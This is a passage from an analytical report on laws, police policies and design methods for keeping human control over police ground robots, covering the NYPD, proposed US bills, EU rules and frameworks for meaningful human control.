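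Isaacs and colleagues propose a fund to compensate people harmed by police robots, modelled on the American programme for vaccine injuries. Manufacturers and police departments would pay into it, and victims could claim without having to overcome qualified immunity. Regulators would set the charge for each product according to its safety features and past claims, with lower charges for safer robots. The fund would probably pay victims sooner than a lawsuit would, but victims could learn less about what happened unless each claim required the police and the manufacturer to hand over the robot's records.

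## Laws and police policies on human control

Liability law mostly applies after a robot has hurt somebody. Laws and police policies can specify in advance which decisions a person must make and what police may not do with a robot. In the United States, many of the rules for ground robots are policies that police departments wrote for themselves or proposals in bills that have not passed.

### New York's policy of manual operation

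The NYPD's policy of 4 February 2026 covers the Digidog, PackBot and Avatar robots. A supervisor from one of two specialist units decides whether a robot is appropriate for the job. A trained operator then drives it, stays at the scene and keeps continuous control. If the robot has an arm, the operator directs each of the arm's movements while watching live video.

The department prohibits officers from using these robots for surveillance, routine patrol, traffic enforcement or crowd control, or to immobilise a vehicle or suspect. It does not arm them or use facial recognition with them. These bans would still be needed under manual control, because an officer with a joystick could use a robot to pin a suspect against a wall, just as software could.

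It is less clear whether manual operation is itself a rule or only a description of current practice. The NYPD expressly prohibits using Spot for patrol or crowd control, but its list of prohibited uses does not include automatic navigation, and Spot can repeat recorded routes. An officer who started a recorded route and walked away would surely breach the policy, because operators have to keep continuous control. It is less obvious whether an officer who stayed and watched with a finger on the stop button would breach it. If this counted as an additional use, the department would at least have to publish an addendum.

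A separate NYPD policy covers Throwbots, 1.3-pound robots that officers can throw through a window. In it, the department states that Throwbots do not operate autonomously or make independent decisions. The same statement would be hard to defend for Digidog, because its software chooses its own footholds.

For each deployment of the three larger robots, officers log the date, time, location, purpose, operator and the person who authorised it. There is no mention of such a log in the Throwbot policy. The NYPD does not keep video, sound or sensor data from any of these robots. This protects the privacy of people whose homes the robots enter. It also means that the log can show who sent a robot and why, but not what the robot did. If Digidog fell on someone on a staircase, investigators might have to rely on witnesses and officers' body cameras. A record of the operator's commands would help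 them and have little effect on anyone's privacy.

The NYPD says it uses the robots only in emergencies, so it does not seek a court's permission first. But its list of uses includes searching for evidence in inaccessible places, which is not always urgent. The ban on patrol applies only to the robots these policies cover. A different policy covered the self-steering K5, so the department could bring in another patrol robot without breaking the ban.

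### A framework that divides decisions by task

The Policing Project's *Police Robots* is a proposed set of rules from a policing research centre at New York University's law school. Friedman, who founded the centre, also co-wrote *Regulating Police Robots*, so the two sources are not independent.

Under the framework in the Policing Project's *Accountability*, human operators decide where a robot goes or patrols and how it interacts with people and its surroundings. The robot may avoid obstacles and hazards by itself, so an officer does not have to steer it. An algorithm could suggest an area to patrol, but a person would have to take part in the decision. The robot would record the operators' commands automatically. To explain an accident like the one in Arizona, the log would also need to include the software's decisions.

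Avoiding an obstacle can be hard to distinguish from interacting with a person. A patrol robot that meets a pedestrian on a narrow pavement has to choose a side to pass on. No operator could reasonably approve every such choice, so the framework presumably leaves them to the robot. But if the robot blocks the pedestrian's way for ten seconds while choosing, it has done something that the Policing Project wants a person to be responsible for. The framework calls only for a "reasonable degree of control", and the Policing Project acknowledges that courts have probably not yet defined this phrase.

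Other parts of the framework keep people involved in tasks other than steering. Only a human operator would be allowed to hold a two-way conversation through the robot, and only after giving their name and agency. Police would generally have to announce in advance where a patrol robot will go and why, partly because a robot at a protest or place of worship could discourage people from attending.

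The Policing Project would also require manufacturers to be able to disable a robot that police use unlawfully. At present, manufacturers decide for themselves what to demand of police. NHPR reports that Boston Dynamics' terms require American police forces to publish a policy on how they will use Spot before they start using it.

The Policing Project's *Force* proposes a moratorium on robots that use force, including less-lethal weapons such as irritants. The Policing Project argues that police currently face too little oversight and liability, and that researchers know too little about how armed robots affect people. It also notes that some people oppose lethal robots but think less-lethal ones could save lives by keeping officers far enough away that they don't need their guns. The moratorium could end after a task force has studied the question, so the proposal doesn't rule out allowing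 such weapons later.

The framework also bars robots from intentionally touching people without their consent or obstructing their movement, except in some rescues and to keep people away from a hazard. In Los Angeles, officers placed Spot between a man on a bus and his gun. The framework would have allowed this only if a gun counts as a hazard. A strict reading would forbid one of the more promising uses of an unarmed robot, so the exception needs clearer wording.

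### A constitutional test for officers at the scene

The US Constitution already limits police force, whatever equipment officers use. In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the Supreme Court held that force must be objectively reasonable from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene. Courts consider how serious the suspected crime was, whether the person posed an immediate threat to officers or others, and whether the person was resisting or fleeing. In *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), the Court held that police may shoot a fleeing suspect only if they have good reason to believe the suspect poses a significant threat of death or serious injury.

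Both cases involved officers who were at the scene and had to decide quickly. An operator in another room often has more time. If a man attacks a robot with a knife, the attack endangers nobody, so it can't justify killing him in self-defence. A threat to a hostage beside him could still justify it. In Dallas, the robot's operator was out of the line of fire, but police could cite the danger to other people.

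A blurred picture from the robot's camera might make a phone look like a pistol and lead the operator to use force. A court could ask whether the operator's belief was reasonable given the picture, or whether it was reasonable to rely on such a poor picture. The second question is fairer to the person on camera, because under the first the police could benefit legally from worse equipment. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the Supreme Court held that courts must consider all the circumstances and not only the moment of the threat. This may help a claimant argue that police should have waited or used a better camera.

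Police may pat someone down for weapons during a stop because a hidden weapon could endanger the officer. *Search*, by the Policing Project, proposes a general ban on pat-downs by robot because a robot lets officers keep a safe distance.

The test is harder to apply if software chooses the force, because a court then has no officer's view of the scene to assess. A court would probably examine the decision to deploy the robot instead. That would be reasonable, but judges would have to ask what the police knew about the software hours or months earlier, which is very different from judging a split-second decision.

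### Massachusetts and the ban on armed robots

On 20 May 2026, the Massachusetts House of Representatives voted 155 to 1 for H.5444, *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (Massachusetts Legislature, 2026). The bill would make it a crime to knowingly make, modify, sell, possess or operate a robotic device that carries a weapon, with a sentence of at least 18 months. Weapons include firearms, explosives, projectiles and chemical irritants.

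The bill defines a "robotic device" as one that moves and operates at a distance from its operator or supervisor, whether it follows commands, responds to sensor data or does both. This covers both a PackBot driven by a person and a K5 that steers itself, so autonomy makes no legal difference. One advantage is that a police force could not avoid the ban by switching between manual and autonomous modes, and a court would not have to establish whether a person was steering. But the bill does not require anyone to watch an unarmed patrol robot or be able to stop it.

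The bill also bans using any robotic device to threaten to commit a crime, or to criminally harass or physically restrain someone. This part expressly applies to officials. It would prevent police from pinning a suspect with an unarmed robot, whether a person or software was steering, but probably not from using a robot's arm to drag away a rifle.

Under two exceptions, police could use armed robots to dispose of explosives and, if there is an imminent threat of death or serious injury, to destroy property. The exceptions also cover disrupters, which bomb squads use to break up a suspected bomb before it can explode. A third exception covers testing and training, but it refers only to the property exception and itself. Read literally, it would let police practise blowing open doors with an armed robot but not disposing of bombs. This is almost certainly a drafting mistake, because bomb disposal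 is the most common and least controversial reason to have such equipment.

The bill's warrant clause applies only to robots with a weapon or disrupter. Police would need a warrant to send such a robot onto private property, or to use it for surveillance, in situations where an officer would need one. In Young's *Mass. House approves 'weaponized' drone bill*, however, Michael Day, who introduced the bill on the House floor, describes the requirement as covering any drone or robot. Mintz's *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics*, a law firm's summary, also leaves out the limit.

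An earlier draft probably explains the confusion. The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2025), from the committee that Day chairs, applied the warrant and reporting clauses to every robotic device. Another committee replaced it with the narrower version on 19 May, the day before the vote. Under that version, the ordinary constitutional rules on searches would still apply to an unarmed robot dog, but the bill would add nothing to them, and police would not have to report the robot's deployments. The public reports would therefore cover mostly bomb disposal calls and omit the kind of work the state police used Spot for in Hyannis.

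The bill had not become law by the end of the summer, and LegiScan's *Legislative Research* (2026) shows that on 2 September its last recorded action was still its referral to a Senate committee on 21 May. The formal session was due to end on 31 July. The legislature can pass bills in informal sessions until January 2027, but a single member can usually block a bill in those sessions. The Senate does not seem opposed to the idea, since it adopted a "Responsible Robotics" amendment to an economic bill in 2024.

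Boston Dynamics supports the legislation and, according to The Robot Report, helped develop the original version. The company has good reasons to want armed robots off the market, including protecting its reputation. The bill also places very little burden on Boston Dynamics, because the company's terms already forbid weapons and the bill does not restrict how its robots navigate.

### Whether the Dallas killing would have been lawful

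The Dallas killing would very probably have been a crime under H.5444. The explosive made the robot an armed robotic device, and police were not disposing of a bomb. They set off the charge beside a wall, but not in order to destroy the wall. Everyone who knowingly built or operated the device could have faced a minimum sentence of 18 months.

A defence lawyer might point out that the 2025 draft applied the weapon ban to any person "whether or not acting under color of law", which includes police. The House removed these words from the weapon ban but kept them in the ban on restraining people, perhaps to exempt police from the weapon ban. This argument is weak because police would not need exceptions for bombs and property if the weapon ban did not apply to them. The officers could also plead necessity, a general defence for people who break the law to prevent a greater harm. That would reopen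 the dispute about whether they could have waited.

The property exception could cause trouble when force aimed at property kills someone. For example, officers might use a robot to blow open a door while a gunman is shooting at hostages, without knowing that he is standing behind it. If the blast kills him, the bill would seem to allow their use of the robot, and a court would have to judge the death under other law.

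The bill's effect on federal agencies is also uncertain. It exempts the US Department of Defense but not the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE. However, the Constitution limits a state's power to prosecute federal officers for doing their jobs, so ICE might still be able to use armed robots.

### California's public votes and failed bans

California relies on elected bodies to approve police robots. Under a 2021 law, AB 481, a police force's governing body must adopt a policy by ordinance before the force acquires or uses certain "military equipment", according to the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's page *AB 481*. For a sheriff, the governing body is the county board of supervisors. The law requires police to explain publicly how they intend to use robots, but it doesn't ban any.

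Under this process, San Francisco's police asked the city's board of supervisors in 2022 to approve a policy that would let them use robots for deadly force in extreme cases. The digital rights group EFF opposed it, warning that police tend to use equipment bought for emergencies more and more casually. The board approved the policy by 8 votes to 3 in November, but a week later, after protests, it unanimously banned the practice for the time being. San Francisco's residents could debate the principle before an emergency, whereas police in Dallas had devised their plan in about 20 minutes with no public rule to guide them.

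Police in nearby Oakland also considered arming a robot in 2022. The Intercept reported that October that they had discussed loading shotgun rounds into a disrupter, and the department then dropped the idea. Bomb squads have good reasons to own disrupters, but a change of ammunition can turn one into a gun, so a rule that covers only the equipment, and not what police may aim it at, may not be enough.

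AB 481 may not cover robots that steer themselves. The California Attorney General's *Guidance re: AB 481* (2024) describes the relevant category as unmanned ground or air vehicles that are "remotely piloted". A joystick-driven robot dog clearly fits, but a K5 that patrols without a driver arguably does not. A court might decide, however, that the ability to override it remotely is enough. If the narrower reading is right, a police force could need approval for a robot that an officer controls throughout but not for one that patrols unwatched. This would make little sense as policy, and the legislature could remove the doubt by deleting "remotely piloted" from the definition.

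California's legislature also tried to ban armed robots directly. AGORA's *California AB 2681 (Weapons Robotic Devices 2024)* (2024) reproduces the bill, whose definition of robots is very similar to the one in Massachusetts. The bill would have let government officials use armed robots only on explosives, to destroy property under an imminent deadly threat, and for related testing and training. The penalty would have been a fine of $100 to $2,000.

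Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 22 September 2024. In his *AB 2681 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he supported the bill's general aim but objected that police sometimes use remotely operated robots to deliver less-lethal force. Such a robot can, for example, force a barricaded armed man out of a building. A lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union replied that legislators of both parties agreed "killer police robots" went too far, according to *Calif. Governor Vetoes Bill Prohibiting Weaponizing Police Drones, Robots* (Vince, 2024).

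The two sides were mostly talking about different weapons. The governor's example was a reason to exempt tear gas, but not to allow guns or bombs, and a narrower bill could have treated them separately. H.5444 has the same problem in Massachusetts, because it would stop police from using a robot to deliver tear gas into a house. An officer might then have to carry the gas closer.

The next Californian bill avoided the governor's objection by exempting police. The California Legislature's *Weapons* (2025), known as SB 93, did not apply to government employees acting within the scope of their jobs. It failed on 2 February 2026. Autonomy mattered in only one part of the bill, which allowed weapons on "nonautonomous" robots built for robot competitions. Those robots therefore needed a human driver, but the bill set no such condition for police robots.

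Proposals elsewhere also differ on whether to cover the police. Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots* describes a New York bill that would exempt them and a Montana bill that would not. Guariglia wrote in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* (30 November 2026) that Americans still had no laws protecting them from police use of armed drones and robots. This is somewhat overstated, because constitutional limits on force also apply to robots. But those limits usually take effect only after police have used force, whereas a ban would stop them from building the weapon.

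### European rules on oversight and self-steering machines

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output and stop them safely. Developers must also help those people stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

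These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have to meet certain EU safety rules.

The list of sensitive uses covers tasks rather than types of robot. It includes several kinds of police work, such as identifying people remotely by their faces and assessing the reliability of evidence, but not driving round a square. A manually driven robot dog with facial recognition could therefore count as high-risk while a self-steering patrol robot does not. For remote facial identification, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law may exempt police if this would be disproportionate. The NYPD's policy prohibits facial recognition on its robots.

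The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, has rules for "autonomous mobile machinery", which can travel and work safely without an operator's constant involvement. The machine must either work in an enclosed area or be able to detect people and obstacles nearby. Where relevant, it must also have a supervisory function that shows a remote supervisor what the machine is doing and alerts them when it needs help. The supervisor may use this function only to start or stop the machine or move it to a safe position. The machine must not run when the function is off.

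Limiting the supervisor to these commands is sensible because people are slow to take over a task they have only been watching. Relying on alerts has the same weakness as Starship's remote help in Tallinn, because a robot may not detect its own mistake.

The regulation excludes machinery specially designed for police or military purposes. Spot is a general industrial robot, so the rules would probably still apply to its manufacturer when a police force buys one. A robot designed only for police could be exempt, even if it ran the same software and worked on the same streets.

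### What triggers each rule

Suppose a police force that drives an unarmed Spot by joystick decides to let it patrol a public square without continuous supervision. The robot's body stays the same, and whether different rules now apply depends heavily on what triggers each rule.

| Rule | Main trigger | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|
| NYPD policy | The robot's model and task | Breaks the policy, which bans patrol and requires continuous control |
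| Policing Project framework (proposed) | The task | Allowed if people choose the area, and police generally announce it in advance |
| Massachusetts H.5444 (not passed) | A weapon, or use of the robot to threaten, harass or restrain | None |
| California's AB 481 | A "remotely piloted" vehicle | The robot may fall outside the law |
| US constitutional test | Intentional force against a person | None, unless the robot uses force |
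| EU AI Act's list of sensitive uses | The task the software performs | None, unless police add a listed use such as facial recognition |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Operation without an operator's constant involvement | The manufacturer must meet the rules for autonomous machines |

Fewer rules depend on where the robot is used, and those that do usually depend on something else as well. H.5444 would require a warrant for some entries onto private property, but only if the robot has a weapon or disrupter. The Machinery Regulation treats an enclosed site differently from an open one because a fence can keep people away from a machine that might not detect them.

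Rules about weapons are the easiest to enforce, because an inspector can see a shotgun on a robot's back. Rules about tasks depend more on honest reporting, because a robot sent to look for a gas leak can also film a protest on the way. Rules about autonomy are even harder to check from outside, because a robot can look the same whether an officer or its software is steering. To enforce them, an investigator would need a record of the robot's mode and who gave each command, and the NYPD's policy does not require officers to keep one.

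## Methods for deciding when a person must stay in control

Nobody can place a walking robot's feet from a distance, so a rule that requires human control of everything a police robot does is impossible to follow. Limiting the rule to "autonomous" robots requires a dividing line that researchers have never agreed on. In *Toward a normative model of meaningful human control over weapons systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini avoid this problem by asking what kinds and levels of control people ought to keep over a weapon, a question that can be answered without settling where automation ends and autonomy begins.

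The same question applies to ground robots, and two published methods help to answer it. One, from engineering psychology, covers how well people work alongside a machine, and the other, from philosophy, covers whether anyone can fairly be held accountable for what the machine does.

### Splitting a task into four stages

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do and doing it. A designer can automate each stage to a different level. The paper uses a ten-point scale for the choice stage. At level 4 the computer suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves, at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to object before it goes ahead, and at level 10 it ignores the person.

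Suppose a robot dog is looking for a man in a house. It gathers information by pointing its thermal camera around a room, and its software analyses the picture by marking a warm shape as a person. An officer or the software then decides whether to go closer, and the robot walks. In the Nottinghamshire trial, an officer could steer throughout while software checked the pictures for weapons. Such a robot has a good deal of automation in its analysis but little in its choice of route, a difference that would not show up on a scale based only on who steers.

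Automated analysis can largely settle a choice before anyone makes it. A NASA slide presentation gives an example from aviation, where a display may show all the nearby aircraft or only the one likely to be the greatest threat. A pilot who sees only that one still decides whether to climb, but can't take account of the aircraft that the software left out. Similarly, an officer who sees only a patrol robot's highest-ranked alerts can't consider the others.

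Parasuraman and colleagues test each proposed level of automation in two rounds. The first round covers human performance, meaning mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency (checking less because the machine is usually right) and loss of skill. The second round covers the reliability of the automation and the harm that a wrong decision or action could do. If the level does badly in either round, the designer picks another and starts again.

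For the weapon-checking software, the first round might show that highlights on the video reduce the officer's workload. But an officer who relies on the highlights may stop looking at the rest of the picture and will probably get worse at spotting weapons unaided. In the second round, the concern is that a missed gun could lead to an officer's death and a false alert to an innocent person's. A sensible design would keep the highlights, always show the whole picture, and let the officer decide whether someone is armed.

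The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a design standard from the American aviation regulator, is stricter and accepts automation only if it improves performance without reducing people's involvement or awareness. Taken literally, this would rule out the locomotion controller, which removes the officer from every decision about footing. The standard is more useful if "involvement" refers to the decisions that the person will have to answer for.

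The four-stage method is more useful for raising questions than for predicting how operators will behave. The human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning agree with a colleague's criticism that models of this type may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions can differ frustratingly from real life. A police force that used the method on paper would still need to watch its officers work with the robot.

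### What makes control meaningful

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) starts from the debate about autonomous weapons. Many governments and campaigners agreed that humans should keep "meaningful" control of such weapons, but nobody had a detailed account of what this meant. Having a person "in the loop" is not enough, because someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop but has too little information and too few options to control anything.

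Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt a theory of everyday responsibility by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza. In that theory, people control an action if the process that leads to it responds to reasons and is their own. A phobia can prevent the process from responding to reasons, and brainwashing can produce a process that is not the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a robot as part of the process through which people act, and from this they derive two necessary conditions for human control.

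The tracking condition requires the robot's behaviour to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts on which those reasons depend. The robot must also behave properly if those facts change, so good results alone do not satisfy the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background, which worked well until the software was shown a husky in the snow and misclassified it.

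If Starship's account is right, the delivery robot that crossed on a red light in Tallinn had a comparable weakness, which had not shown up in thousands of safe crossings. A tester could look for such weaknesses by changing one detail at a time. For example, the tester could show the robot the same crossing with only the pedestrian light changed, or the same corridor with a person lying down instead of standing.

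The condition does not specify whose reasons the robot should track. If an officer uses a joystick to pin a suspect against a wall, the robot tracks the officer's reasons perfectly, but not those of a department that forbids this use of force. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) makes the general point that a system can follow its immediate user perfectly and still fail people further removed from its operation. A joystick therefore doesn't guarantee meaningful human control. The department may also need a limit on how hard the robot can push, or a supervisor watching.

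Philosophers disagree about whether a person has meaningful control over a system that responds to their bad reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it and is clearly guilty. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* describes a stricter view, on which the system must respond to the reasons people ought to act on, not just those that motivate its user. The first view is better for assigning blame, because it stops deliberate misuse from passing as a loss of control. The second is more helpful to a city deciding whether to allow a robot. On either view, someone must decide which reasons are relevant, so tracking is not value-neutral, as *Human-controllable AI* (2025) also points out.

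The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the robot to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. The condition can fail even if everyone means well. For example, a manufacturer's engineers might know that a patrol robot misses low tables but assume that the police will choose suitable places for it. The police might accept responsibility for the square it patrols but believe that it avoids every obstacle. The condition then fails because nobody both understands the robot's limits and accepts responsibility for its effects.

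A person can be responsible for harm without acting at the moment it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of airline pilots, who normally defer to a collision-avoidance system in a split-second emergency. The pilots' duty is to check beforehand, or have others check, that the system will let them do what they ought to do. Similarly, an officer can't correct a robot dog's stumble as it happens, but can find out beforehand how often the robot falls on stairs and clear people from below.

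Designers, in turn, have a duty to make such checks possible. A manufacturer that keeps its robot's fall rates secret makes tracing harder for every police force that buys one. People can also gain control by changing a robot's surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that can't deal safely with cyclists. Similarly, a city could limit a patrol robot to a station concourse after the last train.

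### Attempts to measure control

An inspector cannot see tracking or tracing by looking at a robot, so researchers have tried to make these conditions measurable. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, made an early attempt to derive design requirements from tracking, using cars that can switch between human and automatic driving. In 2025, Suryana and colleagues applied both conditions to interviews with 103 Tesla users. According to a summary in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), they found gaps between what drivers expected and what happened, and found that some drivers followed procedures inconsistently. The method shows where control fails, but does not produce a score for which a regulator could set a pass mark.

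In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) compared what drivers felt with what they did. In a simulator, 24 people steered a car along a country road at 50 km/h with help from automation. In every automated trial, the automation silently failed at some point and steered towards a motorcyclist. In one mode, the driver and the automation turned the wheel together. In the other, the driver could take over completely by applying enough force, and the automation resumed after the driver let go. After each trial, drivers rated statements about their experience, including whether they had enough control and felt responsible.

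Drivers reacted faster when they shared the wheel, but George and colleagues detected reactions differently in the two modes, which may account for part of the difference. Contrary to their prediction, slower reactions were associated with a stronger feeling of control. Some drivers may have waited because they were rightly confident, and others because they were overconfident. Either way, asking officers whether they feel in control of a robot is a poor way to find out whether they could stop it in time. The drivers were all aged 23 to 36 and from a university community, and George and colleagues call their results preliminary.

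*Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2024) deals with a case much closer to police work. Firefighters in Rotterdam already use robots in buildings too dangerous to enter, and mostly drive them remotely. The paper studies a design in which a more autonomous robot would make routine decisions and hand its operator morally sensitive ones, such as whether to risk firefighters' lives to reach a victim. The robot would recognise the sensitive decisions from features such as the number of victims, how long the fire has burned and the risk of collapse. The operator could take back any decision.

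This makes it possible to count failures. If the robot wrongly keeps a morally sensitive decision and the operator takes it back, Verhagen and colleagues call it a hit. If the operator lets it go, it is a miss. The operator's miss rate is then:

miss rate = misses / (hits + misses)

The right party can make nearly all the decisions even when the operator misses many of those that needed a person. Suppose the robot keeps 200 decisions, 10 of which should have gone to the operator. If the operator takes back 7 of those 10 and leaves the rest alone, the right party has made 98.5% of the decisions, but the miss rate is 30%, and the three misses may be the decisions that cost somebody's life.

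Verhagen and colleagues developed these ideas with a focus group of five experts and did not test them on a working robot. The experts also thought that an evaluator needs to know the reasons behind good outcomes to establish that there was human control, since a robot might rescue the right person by luck.

A more basic weakness of the design is that the robot must recognise a moral decision before it can hand it over. Police can avoid much of this problem by listing in advance the kinds of decision that always go to a person.

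### Questions to ask of each decision

The two methods suggest five questions for drawing up such a list:

1. How bad would an error be, and could anyone undo it?
2. Is there time for a person to notice, understand and act?
3. Does the operator see enough to judge?
4. What will the robot do if the link fails?
5. Does the law require a judgment about this particular individual?

The first question comes from the second round of the four-stage method. The second and third apply its concern with human performance to the moment of decision, when a supervisor may already have lost track of the task. The fourth is about tracing, because someone should have chosen and understood the robot's fallback before the robot set off. The fifth covers decisions that the law assigns to officers because of what those decisions require. For example, Isaacs and colleagues note that American police may stop a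 person only on reasonable suspicion of a crime, and argue that this protection should also apply if robots ever carry out stops.

Software should sometimes decide without a person, even when an error could be serious. If a station robot detects someone on the tracks, it would be better for the software to alert the train controllers at once, because waiting for an officer to confirm the detection could be fatal, while a false alarm only delays a train. When wrongly acting and wrongly failing to act would both be grave, and there is no time to consult a person, someone has to decide beforehand whether to send the robot at all.

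A rough calculation can help with less extreme cases. Let p be the chance that the software decides wrongly, h the chance that a person in the same position does, L the loss from an error, and D the cost of interrupting the person and waiting for an answer. Handing over the decision is then worthwhile if

(p − h) × L > D

Suppose software wrongly treats a passenger as armed in 10% of its alerts, an officer who checks the picture makes the same mistake in 4%, and each error costs $20,000 on average. The check saves an average of $1,200 per alert, far more than the $50 that the officer's time might cost. When a robot steers round a litter bin, with error rates of 2% for the software and 1% for a person and a loss of $10 per error, asking a person would save only 10 cents, so the robot should not ask. These figures are invented, and this comparison applies only where the law leaves the choice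 open. If a person errs at least as often as the software, asking them only adds delay.

### Two police robots, decision by decision

The table applies the questions to a quadruped searching a house with an armed suspect inside and to a wheeled robot patrolling a railway station. It shows one defensible way to divide the work between people and robots, which local law may restrict further.

| Decision | Quadruped in the house | Wheeled robot in the station |
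|---|---|---|
| Footing | Software places the feet. An officer decides whether to use the stairs and keeps people off them. | Software controls the wheels, inside a boundary that a person has set well back from platform edges and steps. |
| Route | An officer drives, and software helps to avoid collisions. | Software steers, including round people and luggage. |
| Where to search or patrol | The commander chooses the rooms, within the limits of the warrant or emergency. | Police managers choose the area and hours, and generally announce them. |
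| Identifying a person | Software may point out body heat or a possible weapon. An officer decides who the person is and whether they are armed. | Software may report an event, such as a fall. An officer decides whether to treat anyone as a suspect. |
| Speaking | A negotiator or another officer speaks live. | Software may play general announcements. An identified officer handles any conversation. |
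| Blocking a path | An officer decides, on the commander's orders. | Software gives way. Only a person may order the robot to stand in someone's way, to keep them from a hazard. |
| Using force | The robot carries no weapon. If the law allows one, an officer decides and a supervisor has to unlock it. | The robot carries no weapon and uses no force. |

The two columns differ most on the route. In the house, every room is new, and a wrong turn could put the robot between the suspect and an officer's gun. The officer driving it also knows things its sensors can't detect, such as where colleagues are about to enter. In the station, most wrong turns delay the robot by only a few seconds. If it meets somebody every ten seconds, it has to choose a way past people 360 times an hour, which is too often for any supervisor to think about each choice.

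Deciding where to search involves the law as well as tactics. Isaacs and colleagues propose that police should need a warrant to operate a robot inside a home without consent. After an arrest, American police may make a quick sweep of the home, partly to protect officers. Using a robot weakens that justification, so Isaacs and colleagues suggest allowing a robot sweep only when police have reason to believe that others are there. Software can map a room, but a person should decide whether police have such a reason.

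Identification is the most difficult task for the station because it may produce far more alerts than a person can check. Suppose the robot's software examines 50,000 passengers a day and wrongly flags 1% of them. At two minutes each, an officer would need nearly 17 hours to check the 500 false alerts, and would ignore most of them or approve them at a glance. With a false alert rate of 0.1%, the work would take 100 minutes. The software's error rate therefore helps determine whether human control is possible, and a city should measure it before promising that an officer will check every alert.

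A robot's speech is less risky when it is general. The Policing Project exempts general announcements about an emergency or hazard from its rule that a human must speak, so a robot can automatically play a recorded message telling people to leave by the north exit. But a suspect inside a house might offer to surrender or mention a hostage, and a wrong answer could get someone killed. Negotiation is also slow enough for a person to handle.

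A robot can also block someone's path without being ordered to. If it freezes in a station doorway during a fire, it obstructs people trying to get out, so stopping is no longer the safe choice. A person should therefore choose waiting places along the walls before the patrol begins, and the software should move the robot to the nearest one if it cannot continue its patrol.

Isaacs and colleagues reject autonomous police weapons outright and see a strong case against arming police robots at all. If a city does allow armed robots, they would require the weapon to stay locked until a supervisor had approved its use and certified that the use followed the rules, and they would require an independent public review afterwards. They also suggest allowing such weapons only where they replace lethal force with something less lethal.

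The division of control can change during an operation. Once officers have arrested the suspect and found nobody else in the house, an error in the robot's route matters much less. If the police still have a legal reason to be there, the robot could photograph the rooms on its own.

### When the person only approves

Critics of rules that require human control argue that the person may do little more than approve what the machine proposes. That person can then be blamed for a decision without having really judged it. This problem is serious, and it is most likely when the machine is usually right and the person has many proposals to review.

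The size of the problem depends on how many errors the officer catches, which the written procedure does not show. If 5% of the software's proposals are wrong and the officer catches 80% of those, 1% of all proposals are wrong and still go ahead. If the officer catches only 10%, 4.5% do, barely better than the 5% with no officer.

A police force can test how reliably its officers catch a robot's errors by planting known errors among the robot's proposals during training and counting how many the officers reject. If they reject 50 out of 50 planted errors, their true miss rate is probably below about 6%. Officers may be more careful than usual when they know they are in an exercise, so the force should also plant errors in routine work wherever a wrong approval could do no harm.

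It can also help to have officers record their own view of a picture before they see the software's assessment, which would make it harder to agree without thinking. They need enough time, the power to refuse, and no penalty for refusing. If a force can't provide these, it should drop the automated proposal or stop describing the arrangement as human control.

### When people are slower or less accurate

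Human control can also make results worse, as it does for balance and emergency braking. Those decisions should be left to software, as pilots do with collision avoidance. A requirement for human control is reasonable only if it allows such exceptions.

The objection is more difficult where the machine is better at a judgment that people want to make themselves. People are not neutral judges either. Isaacs and colleagues cite evidence that American police disproportionately stop, search and arrest Black people. They accept that robots could in theory reduce these disparities, but warn that software trained on past enforcement may learn where officers chose to look rather than where people broke the law.

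One reply is that people are owed more than accuracy. Someone police detain can ask the officer for reasons and challenge them in court, which is much harder if the only reason is a score from a neural network. But the chance to challenge an officer's reasons does little for someone the officer shoots after mistaking a phone for a gun, if software would have recognised the phone.

One compromise on the use of force is to let software veto a person's decision to attack but never start an attack. Suppose the officer and the software each mistake a phone for a gun 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, both make the mistake in only one of 400 cases. But if each recognises 90% of real guns, both recognise only 81%, so the veto would sometimes block justified force. That is acceptable when the gun threatens only a robot, but it may not be when the gun threatens a hostage. The errors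 are also unlikely to be fully independent, because a blurred picture can mislead both.

### When the link fails

A strict ban on autonomy can leave a robot stranded if its radio link fails, as the link to the robot dog in Hyannis did during the standoff. A robot stranded inside a house may block stairs that officers or a hostage need. The NYPD's requirement of continuous control arguably has this effect, since a robot that walks back by itself is moving without an operator.

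The tracing condition suggests that an officer can remain responsible for what the robot does after it loses its signal, if the officer chooses that behaviour before the robot enters and understands the risks. The robot might stand still, sit down, or retrace its path until the signal returns. A short retreat restores control sooner than staying put, so a rule that forbids it gives people less control overall.

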